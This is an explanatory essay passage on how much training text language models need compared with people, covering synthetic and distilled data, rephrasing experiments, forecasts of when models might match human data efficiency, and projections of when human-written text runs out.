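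At smaller budgets, repeating good text can work better than adding worse text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, with adjusted weight decay, training for up to ten epochs on DCLM beat one pass through a corpus ten times larger. In that experiment, filtering cut the distinct text needed for training at least tenfold, but the filtering itself required the larger corpus.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

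To measure progress in learning separately from improvements in text, researchers would train models with old and new recipes on the same text, with the same tokeniser, and count the tokens each needs to reach a given score. They would have to tune every recipe equally well and use tests that had not influenced the choice of text. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the saving in tokens depends on model size.

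Patel and Han's newer corpora came from larger crawls as well as better filters, so their 12-fold gain combines the effects of both. An experiment could isolate the effect of the filters by holding the recipe fixed and applying every curation method to the same raw pool.

The Slowrun contest already meets part of this standard because its entrants all train on the same text. Better text selection therefore cannot explain their 12.9-fold saving, though extra compute explains part of it.

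### Schooling is curated too

A comparison with people should probably allow curated text, because people also learn from selected material. Teachers choose textbooks, textbook writers leave out most of what they have read, and adults simplify what they say to young children. If discarded web pages count towards a model's total, the books a teacher read and rejected should count towards a pupil's. Counting only what each learner takes in is simpler and treats both alike.

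Under that rule, better curation narrows the gap even though the learning method stays the same. But schooling probably explains only a small part of the human advantage. Children learn to talk before they go to school, mostly from everyday conversation rather than lessons. BabyLM entrants trained models on text suited to children, and the models still did poorly on everyday knowledge.

The tests need to be chosen as carefully as the training text. A school-leaver can do many things that no exam covered, such as calming an upset friend or finding the way around an unfamiliar town. If developers chose a model's training text to raise its scores, the model should be tested on tasks they did not have in mind when choosing that text.

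## Should machine-written text count as training data?

Developers select training text written by people, and they also use models to write more. A model might rewrite a forum post as an encyclopedia article, invent a textbook chapter or make thousands of attempts at a maths problem. NVIDIA offers a pipeline for generating 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data from web pages. That is 10,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, so the gap in data efficiency between models and people depends heavily on whether those tokens count.

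### One model, four totals

Suppose a student model learns partly from text that a teacher model wrote. We could count every token the student processes, including repeats, or count each distinct token once, whoever wrote it. We could instead count only the distinct text that people wrote, or add to that the human-written text that trained the teacher, since the student benefits from it indirectly.

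The totals can differ enormously. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 short explanations for each document, averaging 424 tokens each, which added about 2.2 billion tokens. The student went through the human text 32 times, and that text made up a tenth of its training mix, so it processed 32 × 200 million / 0.1 = 64 billion tokens. The last row of the table treats all 15 trillion of Llama's training tokens as distinct and human-written.

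| What counts | Student's total | Multiple of an adult's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token processed | 64 billion | 320 |
| Unique tokens | 2.4 billion | 12 |
| Unique human-written tokens | 200 million | 1 |
| Human-written tokens, including the teacher's | 15 trillion | 75,000 |

The student is far less capable than an adult, so none of these multiples measures the remaining gap. But if a student like this ever matched an adult, one person could say that machines had reached human data efficiency, and another could say they still needed 75,000 times as much text.

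### Where the information comes from

When an outside model rephrases a page, most of the facts come from the page, but the model can add its own knowledge. In the example above, Llama was prompted to supply missing background and reasoning, so the student may have learned facts that aren't in its 200 million tokens.

Distillation from a stronger teacher can depend even more on the teacher's knowledge. A teacher that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords must draw nearly all the content from its own training. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that distillation is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface, but not its training tricks.

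A student model trained only on a teacher model's output has no human text in its training data. If we counted only human text, the student would be infinitely data-efficient, however much text its teacher needed.

Some methods need no outside teacher. A model trained only on the student's corpus can write more text, but that corpus is its only source of facts about the world. Developers can also train on abstract data, such as patterns generated by a simple program. These patterns contain no facts about the world, but they may teach a model to look for rules.

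### Writing more from the same corpus

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tested how much a model can gain from text generated from its own corpus. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text. They then found pairs of related documents in the corpus and trained the model to write the second document when given the first. This generator wrote 75 billion tokens of new text. For example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans when given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. The team then trained a fresh model on both the human and the generated text.

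They compared this model with one trained on the 10 billion human tokens repeated 20 times and one trained on 200 billion distinct human tokens. All three processed 200 billion tokens in their final training. They then repeated the experiment with 50 billion human tokens and a trillion tokens of training. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Training text | 10 billion human tokens | 50 billion human tokens |
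|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Human text and generated text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more human text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

In the smaller experiment, the generated text provided 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much human text. In the larger one, it provided 48%, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much human text. Yang and colleagues report a best result of 60% across all their experiments.

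These percentages must be converted to get data-efficiency multipliers. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of distinct text, 42% of the gain from a 20-fold increase is worth about 20^0.42, or 3.5, times as much text. The multiplier may be only about 2, because four passes through a text can be nearly as good as fresh text, so 50 billion tokens might have provided almost the whole gain.

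The baseline may also have been weak. The team used the same training settings for every run, and heavy repetition usually works better with stronger weight decay. Doubling the student's size, with no generated text, raised accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from the new method.

The generated text helped even though processing a corpus cannot add information about the world that the corpus lacks, and this generator also introduced mistakes. An automated check found factual errors in 15% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the human documents.

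This method seems to help because ordinary training misses much of what a corpus contains. A model learns to predict each document separately, so it can miss what related documents have in common. A model that reads "A is B" also often fails to learn that B is A until another text states it in that order. A learner that extracted everything from its corpus the first time would gain nothing from this method.

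Even this experiment had outside help, because the team used a small Qwen 3 model to find related documents. If we count that model as a teacher, we have to add its 36 trillion training tokens to the smaller experiment's 10 billion. That seems too strict, because the model only matched documents and wrote none of the text. Yang and colleagues think their own model could eventually do the matching.

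### Rephrasing with an outside model

In the experiments with Llama, Kim and colleagues first had it rewrite each web document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia and shuffled the rewrites into the training text. They then tried two kinds of "megadoc", a long document built from a single source. One kind joins all the rewrites end to end and puts the original last. The other inserts explanations between pieces of the original. The losses marked "about" are converted from the published multipliers using the team's reference curve.

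| Training text | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million human tokens | 3.55 | 1 |
| With 32 shuffled versions of each document | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| With the versions joined together | about 3.37 | 1.64 |
| With explanations inserted | about 3.34 | 1.80 |

These multipliers count only the human text that the student read. Ordinary training would need about 360 million human tokens to match the best student, and Llama's training used roughly 42,000 times that amount. The method is useful to a developer who already has Llama, but it doesn't show that a model could reach this loss with less text in total.

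Kim and colleagues argue that knowledge transferred from Llama accounts for only part of the benefit. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the synthetic text than the smaller student did, although a stronger student should have less to learn from the same teacher.

They also describe an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from its own rephrasings of articles. Repeated training on the original 1.3 million tokens improved its accuracy on questions about the articles by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of rephrasings improved it by 16.6%. No stronger model wrote the rephrasings, but Llama had already learned to write from trillions of tokens. Rephrasings from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama helped little and sometimes did harm.

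A model trained on only as much text as a person encounters might therefore be unable to write useful rephrasings for itself, which is why Kim and colleagues used Llama. But gains of this size may not require outside text, since the student that the team distilled from eight models in 2025 reached a loss of 3.36 without it. The two experiments used slightly different samples and settings, so the 0.02 difference in loss means little.

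Other studies suggest that a model doesn't have to be very strong to rephrase text well. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens and found no benefit from generators larger than 1 billion parameters. Turning pages into tables, maths problems, tutorials or FAQs worked better than curated web text. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) likewise found that a rephraser's quality did not predict how useful its text would be. Rephrasing may depend more on basic language skill than on expert knowledge. However, even a small generator may have trained on trillions of tokens.

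### The limits of rephrased text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. Training on the rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone.

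That saving is much larger than the 1.48-fold saving from Llama's shuffled rephrasings, but the baselines are very different. Kang and colleagues compared their mixture with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page as clear English has some of the same effect as filtering, so a comparison with well-filtered text might show a smaller saving. They also found that synthetic text helped larger models less, and that these models tolerated less of it in the mixture.

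Invented textbook chapters did worse than rewritten pages. Models trained only on these chapters had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture that was one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew.

Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of this with rephrased text, but mixtures containing generated textbook chapters showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. They tested only one round of training on machine-written text, so their results don't show what would happen if each new model trained mainly on the previous model's output.

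The supply of useful synthetic text may also be limited. Developers can always generate more, but a model may have little left to learn from it. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated maths text by recombining ideas from different documents. The gains from training on more of this text gradually faded at around 300 billion tokens.

### Patterns without words

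A teacher's knowledge cannot explain the gains in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), because the synthetic data contains no language. The data consists of sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random parameters sets each cell's new state from the states of the cell and its neighbours. Each sequence follows a different rule, so a model must infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

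Models trained on 164 million tokens of these grids before moving on to text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way needed about 61 billion tokens of educational web pages to match the final loss of an ordinary model trained on 98 billion, a 1.6-fold speedup. By this measure, each grid token saved more than 200 tokens of text.

Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text was less effective, even though that is ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues think the grids teach models to infer rules from context. Models trained on the grids had 22 times as many components that look back for a matching pattern as models with random parameters. Researchers associate such components with learning from examples in a prompt.

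The improvements on reasoning tests were much smaller. On school maths problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Similar methods have been hard to replicate. An earlier study reported that a model needed 33% less text after training on sequences of matching brackets, but this was based on a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested the method on six European languages, with three random starting points for each set-up. Changing only the starting point often turned a gain into a loss. Results were more reliable for English, where the smallest models gained in all three runs in seven of eight set-ups. Lee and colleagues used richer patterns, larger models and several starting points, so their result is probably more reliable, but it still needs an independent test.

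If the saving holds up, it is a clear case of needing less human text. The grids take some compute, but they contain no human writing and don't require a teacher model trained on it.

### Replay and imagination

Text that a model generates for itself contains no new observations of the world, which is a good reason to leave it out of a count of training data. People also go over old conversations and imagine future ones, and we don't add those words to the 100 million counted for a child. Counting the model's generated text but not a person's imagined conversations would make the gap in data efficiency look larger than it is.

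Steven Byrnes thinks comparisons with people should count the experience a system generates for itself. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, which he says took 40 million games. Even if AlphaZero had needed an outside simulator for only 100 games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would consider the 40 million games very important for understanding how it learned. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play only 73,000, so leaving out self-play would hide a more than 500-fold difference.

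Byrnes also argues that replay doesn't give people much extra data, because it replaces sensory input. Someone replaying a chess game in their head is mostly not paying attention to what is in front of them. At 2,000 words an hour, a person who talked silently to themselves for every waking hour until age 18 would produce about 280 million tokens and have no time left to listen to anyone else. The student model in the megadocs experiment processed 64 billion tokens.

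This limit assumes that people replay experience at roughly normal speed. If the brain also runs simulations much faster and without awareness, a person's total could be far higher. Byrnes finds that implausible, but nobody has a count that would settle the question.

He accepts that replay and repetition are useful for a developer who has plenty of compute but little data, but he objects to using them to argue that a machine learns as people do. That distinction seems right, because a student trained on 200 million tokens of text and then on 64 billion tokens of rehearsal needs little text but far more practice than a person gets.

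### Attempts at tasks

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation in which a model learns from its own graded attempts at tasks. Unlike rephrasing, grading can supply information that the model didn't have.

Suppose people write 10,000 tasks of 200 tokens each, and a model makes 1,000 attempts at each task, using 5,000 tokens per attempt. The model processes 50 billion tokens, nearly all of them unique, but the human-written tasks contain only 2 million. If we also count the text the model learned from before it could attempt the tasks, we have to add its whole pretraining set.

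The grader adds little information. Ten million pass-or-fail marks carry at most 10 million bits, or about 2.5 million tokens of text at 4 bits a token. In this example, the model processes roughly 11,000 times the token equivalent of the tasks and marks combined.

Some attempts produce more outside information than a mark, such as an error message from a program or a web page the model has never seen. These are new observations and should count as data, even if the model's own reasoning does not. ARC-AGI-3 makes a similar distinction by counting a player's moves but not the thinking between them. The same rule works for people, as we would count a learner's hour of driving as experience but not the time spent imagining the route beforehand.

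### Choosing a count

Questions about the scarcity of text call for counting unique human-written tokens, because a developer who is running short can use an existing teacher model without using up more human-written text. Measuring how much text AI developers needed to get this far also requires counting the teacher's training text. Any page that trained both the teacher and the student should count only once.

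A comparison with people should start by counting the unique tokens a learner takes in from outside, whether a person or another model wrote them. A child's total includes words from well-read adults, but not everything those adults have read. Text that a model generates from its own corpus is more like imagination, so it belongs in a separate count of tokens processed, which measures practice.

The teacher's training text should still appear alongside that comparison, because human teachers need far less. If a pupil had 50 teachers, everything they had taken in by adulthood would total 10 billion tokens, and Llama's 15 trillion is 1,500 times as much. A student model that matched a person only by learning from Llama would show that a machine can learn efficiently from a good teacher, but not that machines could become capable with as little text as people need.

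The compute total should include every token processed, including the ones the teacher reads and writes. Training the student in the megadocs experiment took about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. If Llama reread the whole document for each explanation it wrote, without saving any of that work, the reading took about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. Generating the synthetic text may therefore have taken more compute than training on it. Training Llama itself took about 6,000 times as much compute as training the student, but Meta had already done that, and any number of students can learn from the same teacher.

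## When do the trends put machines level with people?

If data needs keep falling at a steady rate, the wait until models match people is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly data-efficiency rate)

Most measured rates are for compute, so they have to be converted first. Under the square-root conversion, the logarithm of the data saving is half that of the compute saving, and the formula becomes

years = 2 × log(gap) / log(yearly compute-efficiency rate)

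For a 100,000-fold gap and a compute need that falls threefold a year, that is 2 × 5 / 0.477, or about 21 years.

| Gap today | Compute need falls 1.24-fold a year | 1.57-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 21 years | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 64 years | 31 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 100,000-fold | 107 years | 51 years | 21 years | 10 years |

The two lowest rates come from Patel and Han's experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The first includes only gains from better training recipes, and the second also includes gains from better text. The threefold rate is the rounded estimate from Ho and colleagues, and the tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI. The largest gap is close to the ratio between Llama 3.1's training text and a 12-year-old's 100 million words. The dates in that row, counted from the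 end of 2026, put machines level with people between about 2037 and the 2130s.

Each of these figures assumes that the rate stays constant until the gap closes, and the 107-year figure extrapolates a century ahead from a six-year record.

Another limitation of the formula is that the historical rates only measure how fast the data needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If the text needed to match Llama 3.1 fell 110,000-fold, a new model could equal Llama 3.1 after reading about as much as a 12-year-old has heard. That wouldn't make it equal to the 12-year-old, who is better than Llama at some things and worse at others.

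Developers probably wouldn't train on so little text either. Training sets grew more than 130-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 4 Scout in 2025. If the text needed for a given performance fell 1.7-fold a year, it would have fallen about 14-fold over those five years, but developers used their better methods to build better models instead.

### Which input matters most

The date depends more on the yearly rate than on the size of the gap. Increasing the gap from 10-fold to 100,000-fold makes the wait five times as long, while switching from the fastest rate in the table to the slowest makes it almost eleven times as long. If the gap is ten times larger than estimated, the wait grows by two years at the fastest rate, four at the threefold rate and 21 at the slowest.

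When progress is slow, small errors in the estimated rate also change the projected time by many years. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation interval around their 1.24-fold estimate is 1.19 to 1.29. Across that interval, the time to close the 100,000-fold gap ranges from 90 to 132 years, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger.

The next table starts from a central case and changes one assumption at a time.

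| Assumption | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Central case: 100,000-fold gap, compute need falls 3-fold a year, square-root conversion | 21 |
| The gap is 1,000-fold | 13 |
| The gap is a million-fold | 25 |
| Compute need falls 50-fold a year | 6 |
| Compute need falls 2-fold a year | 33 |
| Better methods save data but not parameters | 10 |
| Better methods save parameters but not data | Never |
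| Two-thirds of the yearly gain comes from better text, and only the rest counts | 63 |

The 2-fold and 50-fold rates are the ends of Ho's 80% interval. The conversion from compute to data matters about as much as the rate, but has less evidence to support it.

A forecaster could avoid the conversion by using Ho and colleagues' separate estimate for data. In their preferred fit, effective data grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would close a 100,000-fold gap in 13 years. But Whitfill's first-pass correction to that estimate, based on the same 231 models, lowers the growth to about 10% a year and extends the wait to about 120 years.

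### Counting only better learning

A cautious forecast would leave out gains from selecting better text, which Patel and Han describe as using up a finite stock.

If only better recipes count, the wait to close a 100,000-fold gap rises from 51 years to 107. If recipes and text together kept up the 1.57-fold rate for ten more years, and text then stopped improving, closing the gap would still take about 96 years.

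Other estimates of progress in learning are more optimistic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6-fold a year, which implies a wait of 49 years. Removing two-thirds of Ho's tenfold rate, on a logarithmic scale, leaves about 2.2-fold a year, which shortens the wait to 30 years. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimated only 1.35-fold a year for models trained on about as much text as a person takes in, which implies 77 years. That rate may be the most relevant, since a model that matched people would have to learn from about that much text.

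Dwarkesh Patel doubts there is a trend to extend. In his essay on data for Dwarkesh Podcast, he writes that it isn't clear developers have made much progress on training sample efficiency in the last few years, as opposed to broadening and improving the data. If the true rate is 1, meaning no improvement, its logarithm is zero and the formula gives no date.

### One-off gains

A one-off gain, such as a new method that halves the data a model needs, brings the date forward by

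log(size of the gain) / log(yearly data-efficiency rate)

years.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, describes a transformer that matches the standard design's quality with roughly half the training data. A standard transformer uses what it stores about each token both to predict the next token and to help with later predictions, and the paper's design separates these two functions. It also adds a processing step per token, which requires more compute.

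A twofold saving brings the date forward by about 15 months if compute needs fall threefold a year, and by more than six years at the 1.24-fold rate. The forecaster should add this saving separately only if the yearly rate doesn't already include it. Historical rates include the gains from many such inventions, so adding this year's gain to a rate that assumes such inventions will continue would count it twice.

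Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 17 improvements of this size, and each would have to keep its full effect when combined with the others. In the paper, the saving grew with scale, which helps developers of large models. But the saving may be smaller for a model trained on a few hundred million tokens, which is the relevant scale for a comparison with people.

### Why the savings don't multiply

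The largest data savings from earlier sections overlap heavily, so multiplying them overstates the combined saving. Unlimited model size saves up to 8.5-fold, Kim and colleagues' ensembles save 5.17-fold and the best Slowrun result saves 12.9-fold, for a product of about 570.

In the scaling law, an infinitely large model removes the whole size penalty, leaving none for other methods to remove. Kim and colleagues' baseline already used the best model size for 200 million tokens, far above the roughly 10 million parameters of a compute-optimal model. Their 5.17-fold figure also assumes unlimited size. Slowrun's winning entries combine ensembling, large models and strong weight decay, so the 12.9 figure includes savings from all three.

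Kim and colleagues found that the saving from size also depends on strong weight decay. When Q Labs developed the first Slowrun entry, a model with 1.4 billion parameters likewise beat one with 2.7 billion until the team made the weight decay much stronger.

Kim and colleagues' results show how large the double counting can be. Strong weight decay and unlimited model size together give a 2.29-fold data saving. An unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models reaches a loss of 3.27, which converts to a saving of about 3.65-fold. Multiplying the two savings gives 8.4, but the estimate for an unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size is only 5.17. Both savings include the gain from tuning weight decay, which is about 1.6-fold for a single 300-million-parameter model. Dividing 8.4 by 1.6, so that this gain is counted only once, gives about 5.2. In this case, then, the combined gain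 is close to the product of the separate gains once the overlap is removed.

Sometimes one method directly weakens another. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, but Mandal and colleagues found that training each copy of a model on the previous copy's predictions made the copies more alike. The ensemble still improved because the gains in each copy outweighed the lost variety.

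Compute used on one method is also unavailable for others. With a budget of four epochs, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.365 by training one model for all four, and 3.687 by training four models for one epoch each and averaging them. Ensembling only became worthwhile once each model had trained long enough to be useful.

### Steady growth or a ceiling

The Slowrun contest has a short record of dated results on the same text, so it can show how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. The first six multipliers in the table below run from 26 February to 23 April 2026. Fitting their logarithms by least squares, with t as the number of days since the first entry, gives

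steady growth: 5.4 × e^(0.0178t)

saturating growth: 11.6 × e^(−e^(−0.11t))

The first curve doubles every 39 days forever. The second rises quickly and then levels off at 11.6. Neither curve was fitted to the June result, so it can serve as a test of both. The table places that result in mid-June, but the exact date doesn't matter much.

| Date in 2026 | Measured multiplier | Steady growth | Saturating growth |
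|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.9 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 27 February | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 7 March | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | 10.1 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| 31 March | 11.0 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| 23 April | 12.1 | 14.7 | 11.6 |
| June | 12.9 | 38 | 11.6 |

The steady curve overestimates the June result threefold. It would reach a 1,000-fold saving in mid-December 2026 and a 100,000-fold saving by the end of August 2027, while the saturating curve never reaches either.

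The saturating curve did much better, but its ceiling was already too low in April. Ceilings fitted to short records often change when someone has a new idea. In the contest's two-hour track, two changes in April lowered the loss by a total of 0.015, and then a single change to the weight-decay and learning-rate schedules lowered it by 0.038. The contest is also a poor stand-in for the whole field, because its entrants began by adding techniques that already existed.

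The case for a ceiling is stronger for some kinds of progress. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law in which each corpus has a minimum loss that further training on it can't get below. Under this law, using more compute on the same text can't keep producing savings at a steady rate.

The content of the text sets another limit. No learning method can extract facts that a 12-year-old's 133 million tokens don't contain, so on a test of broad factual knowledge the saving must eventually stop growing. Reasoning or the ability to learn a new job may have no such limit within the range that matters.

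Even a mild slowdown has a large effect over decades. In the central case, data needs fall 1.73-fold in the first year and the 100,000-fold gap closes in 21 years. If each year's gain were 3% smaller than the last, measured on a logarithmic scale, closing the gap would take 33 years. If each were 5% smaller, the total saving would approach a limit of 59,000-fold, so the gap would never close. Nobody could detect either slowdown in the existing data.

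### What earlier forecasts assumed about data

Forecasters have extrapolated AI progress for years, mostly to predict when AI would transform the economy, but their assumptions about data are still useful to check.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from six "biological anchors". As Epoch AI summarises them, one anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Three others start from the brain's processing power and use scaling laws to estimate the training data a neural network of that size would need. They differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a small change helps or harms the system's performance. A fifth sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome and assumes that a single data point can span several years. The sixth uses the computation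 performed during evolution.

The lifetime anchor in effect assumes human-level data efficiency, since it allows a machine only as much experience as a person gets. The neural-network anchors assume that machines will remain much less efficient than people and that developers will supply the extra data. Cotra's forecast therefore didn't require machines to match human data efficiency.

Cotra assumed that data needs grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, but the Chinchilla results two years later suggested that they grow in direct proportion. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton calculated that if transformative models were 100,000 times larger than the models of the time, they would need ten times more training compute than Cotra's report implied, because 100,000^0.2 is 10.

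That correction alone would have pushed the forecast later. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, and this error mattered more. Cotra's original median was around 2050. Ho's review for Epoch AI reports an argument that that date may have been more than a decade too late, and places Cotra's more recent estimate in the 2030s. Developers found more compute, better methods and more text sooner than expected, while the gap in data efficiency stayed large.

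Also in 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used GPT-3's published results, which cover eight models of different sizes, to project how larger models would do on standard tests. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their results show the effect of adding parameters but provide no evidence about whether models could need less text.

Later models departed from the pattern such a projection assumes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about an eighth of GPT-3's parameters and used similar training compute, but it scored far higher on MMLU. A curve fitted to one generation of models can't account for better methods or better text in the next.

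Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* criticised Cotra's model for having too many free variables and tried to replace the biological anchors with a scaling law. It estimates how low a model's loss must be before a judge would need a very long text to tell the model's work from a human expert's. The Chinchilla formula then gives the compute needed to reach that loss. Epoch AI combined this with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 57% by 2030.

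For each simulated year, this forecast tests whether effective compute exceeds the requirement, but it has no separate test for whether enough text exists. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^30 operations would use about 1.8 quadrillion tokens, more than seven times the 240-trillion-token pool behind DCLM.

Unlike the table at the start of this section, Epoch's model puts a ceiling on algorithmic progress. The median ceiling, from a poll of Epoch's staff, was a compute saving of about 160,000-fold relative to 2023, which the square-root conversion turns into a data saving of about 400-fold. Across Epoch's full range of ceilings, the chance that the ceiling is high enough to close the gap is 93% for a 10-fold gap, 41% for a 1,000-fold gap and 16% for a 100,000-fold gap. The staff were estimating compute savings and may have had no view on data, but the calculation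 shows that a plausible ceiling could easily prevent machines from ever matching human data efficiency.

### Forecasts of human-level data efficiency

No published forecast appears to extend a measured trend in data efficiency to the human level. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress from 2025, comes closest to giving a date. In it, AI systems begin 2027 about as data-efficient as those of 2025 and overtake people by the end of 2027. The scenario assumes that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Forethought also expects this kind of acceleration, which an extrapolation at a constant rate leaves out.

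*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives no date, but in a reply to Steven Byrnes it estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The model would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Two years is about 17,500 hours, far more than a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the time the teenager has spent awake.

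Another commenter on the essay thinks the ingredients needed may already exist, just as the transformer's ingredients existed long before anyone combined them. But since no language model uses them in practice, the commenter sees "no clear roadmap" for when leading models will match human data efficiency.

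## Will human-written text run out first?

In most of the projections above, machines match human data efficiency a decade or more from now. Human-written text could become scarce much sooner, because training sets have grown far faster than the web.

The best-known forecasts of when this will happen come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and lower-quality text some time between 2030 and 2050.

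The first of those dates was too early. The forecast assumed there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, but in 2025 Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on four times as many tokens, though some of them represented images. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) had already explained in *Will we run out of data?* why the estimate was too low. Carefully filtered web pages were better training text than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

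### How much usable text exists

In the full paper, first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they allow for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

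Based on filtering experiments, they then assume that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing copies. They also count repeated passes, which they assume are worth up to five times as much text as a single pass. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The quality adjustment is the weaker of the two because there is no agreed measure of quality. DCLM's filter kept less than 2% of a 240-trillion-token pool, although many of the pages it dropped were copies. A developer that selective would have far fewer than 300 trillion tokens to use, but one training a very large model could probably accept worse pages and would have more.

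To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues average two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from a starting point of 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from expected compute, C, and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

D = √(20 × C/6).

Demand reaches the effective stock in 2028 in the median case, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text, so that the models need less compute to run, would reach that point sooner. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves to 2027, and at 100 times, to 2025.

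### What has happened since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, raises the estimated growth of training sets to 2.7-fold a year and suggests that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Elsewhere it gives a looser limit, before 2030. The faster growth rate fits Meta's published totals, which rose from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout a year later.

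The forecast for 2026 is hard to check because developers of the leading closed models keep their token totals secret. If the largest training sets had doubled every year since Scout's release in April 2025, they would now contain about 125 trillion tokens. The unconfirmed upper estimate for closed models is around 200 trillion. Both figures are below 300 trillion but above the low end of the estimated stock.

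Compute gives a rough cross-check. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Compute-optimal pretraining with all of that compute would have required about 41 trillion tokens. Using the whole stock of text would take about 100 times as much compute. The largest runs would reach that level in mid-2028 if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

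### The race between text and demand

The time until demand reaches the stock is

years = log(stock / training set) / log(growth in demand / growth in stock).

The compute-optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year if pretraining compute grows fourfold. The web grows by about 3% a year. Training text that starts at 40 trillion tokens would therefore outgrow a stock of 300 trillion in about three years, or by spring 2028 counting from Scout's release.

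After that, data efficiency would have to rise by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year to make up for the missing text. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| What sets demand | Growth in demand per year | Years until 100 trillion | Years until 300 trillion | Years until 1,000 trillion | Yearly data saving needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth of training sets | 2.7-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.6-fold |
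| Compute grows 5-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.2-fold |
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 2.0-fold | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.9-fold |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.6-fold | 2.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.5-fold |

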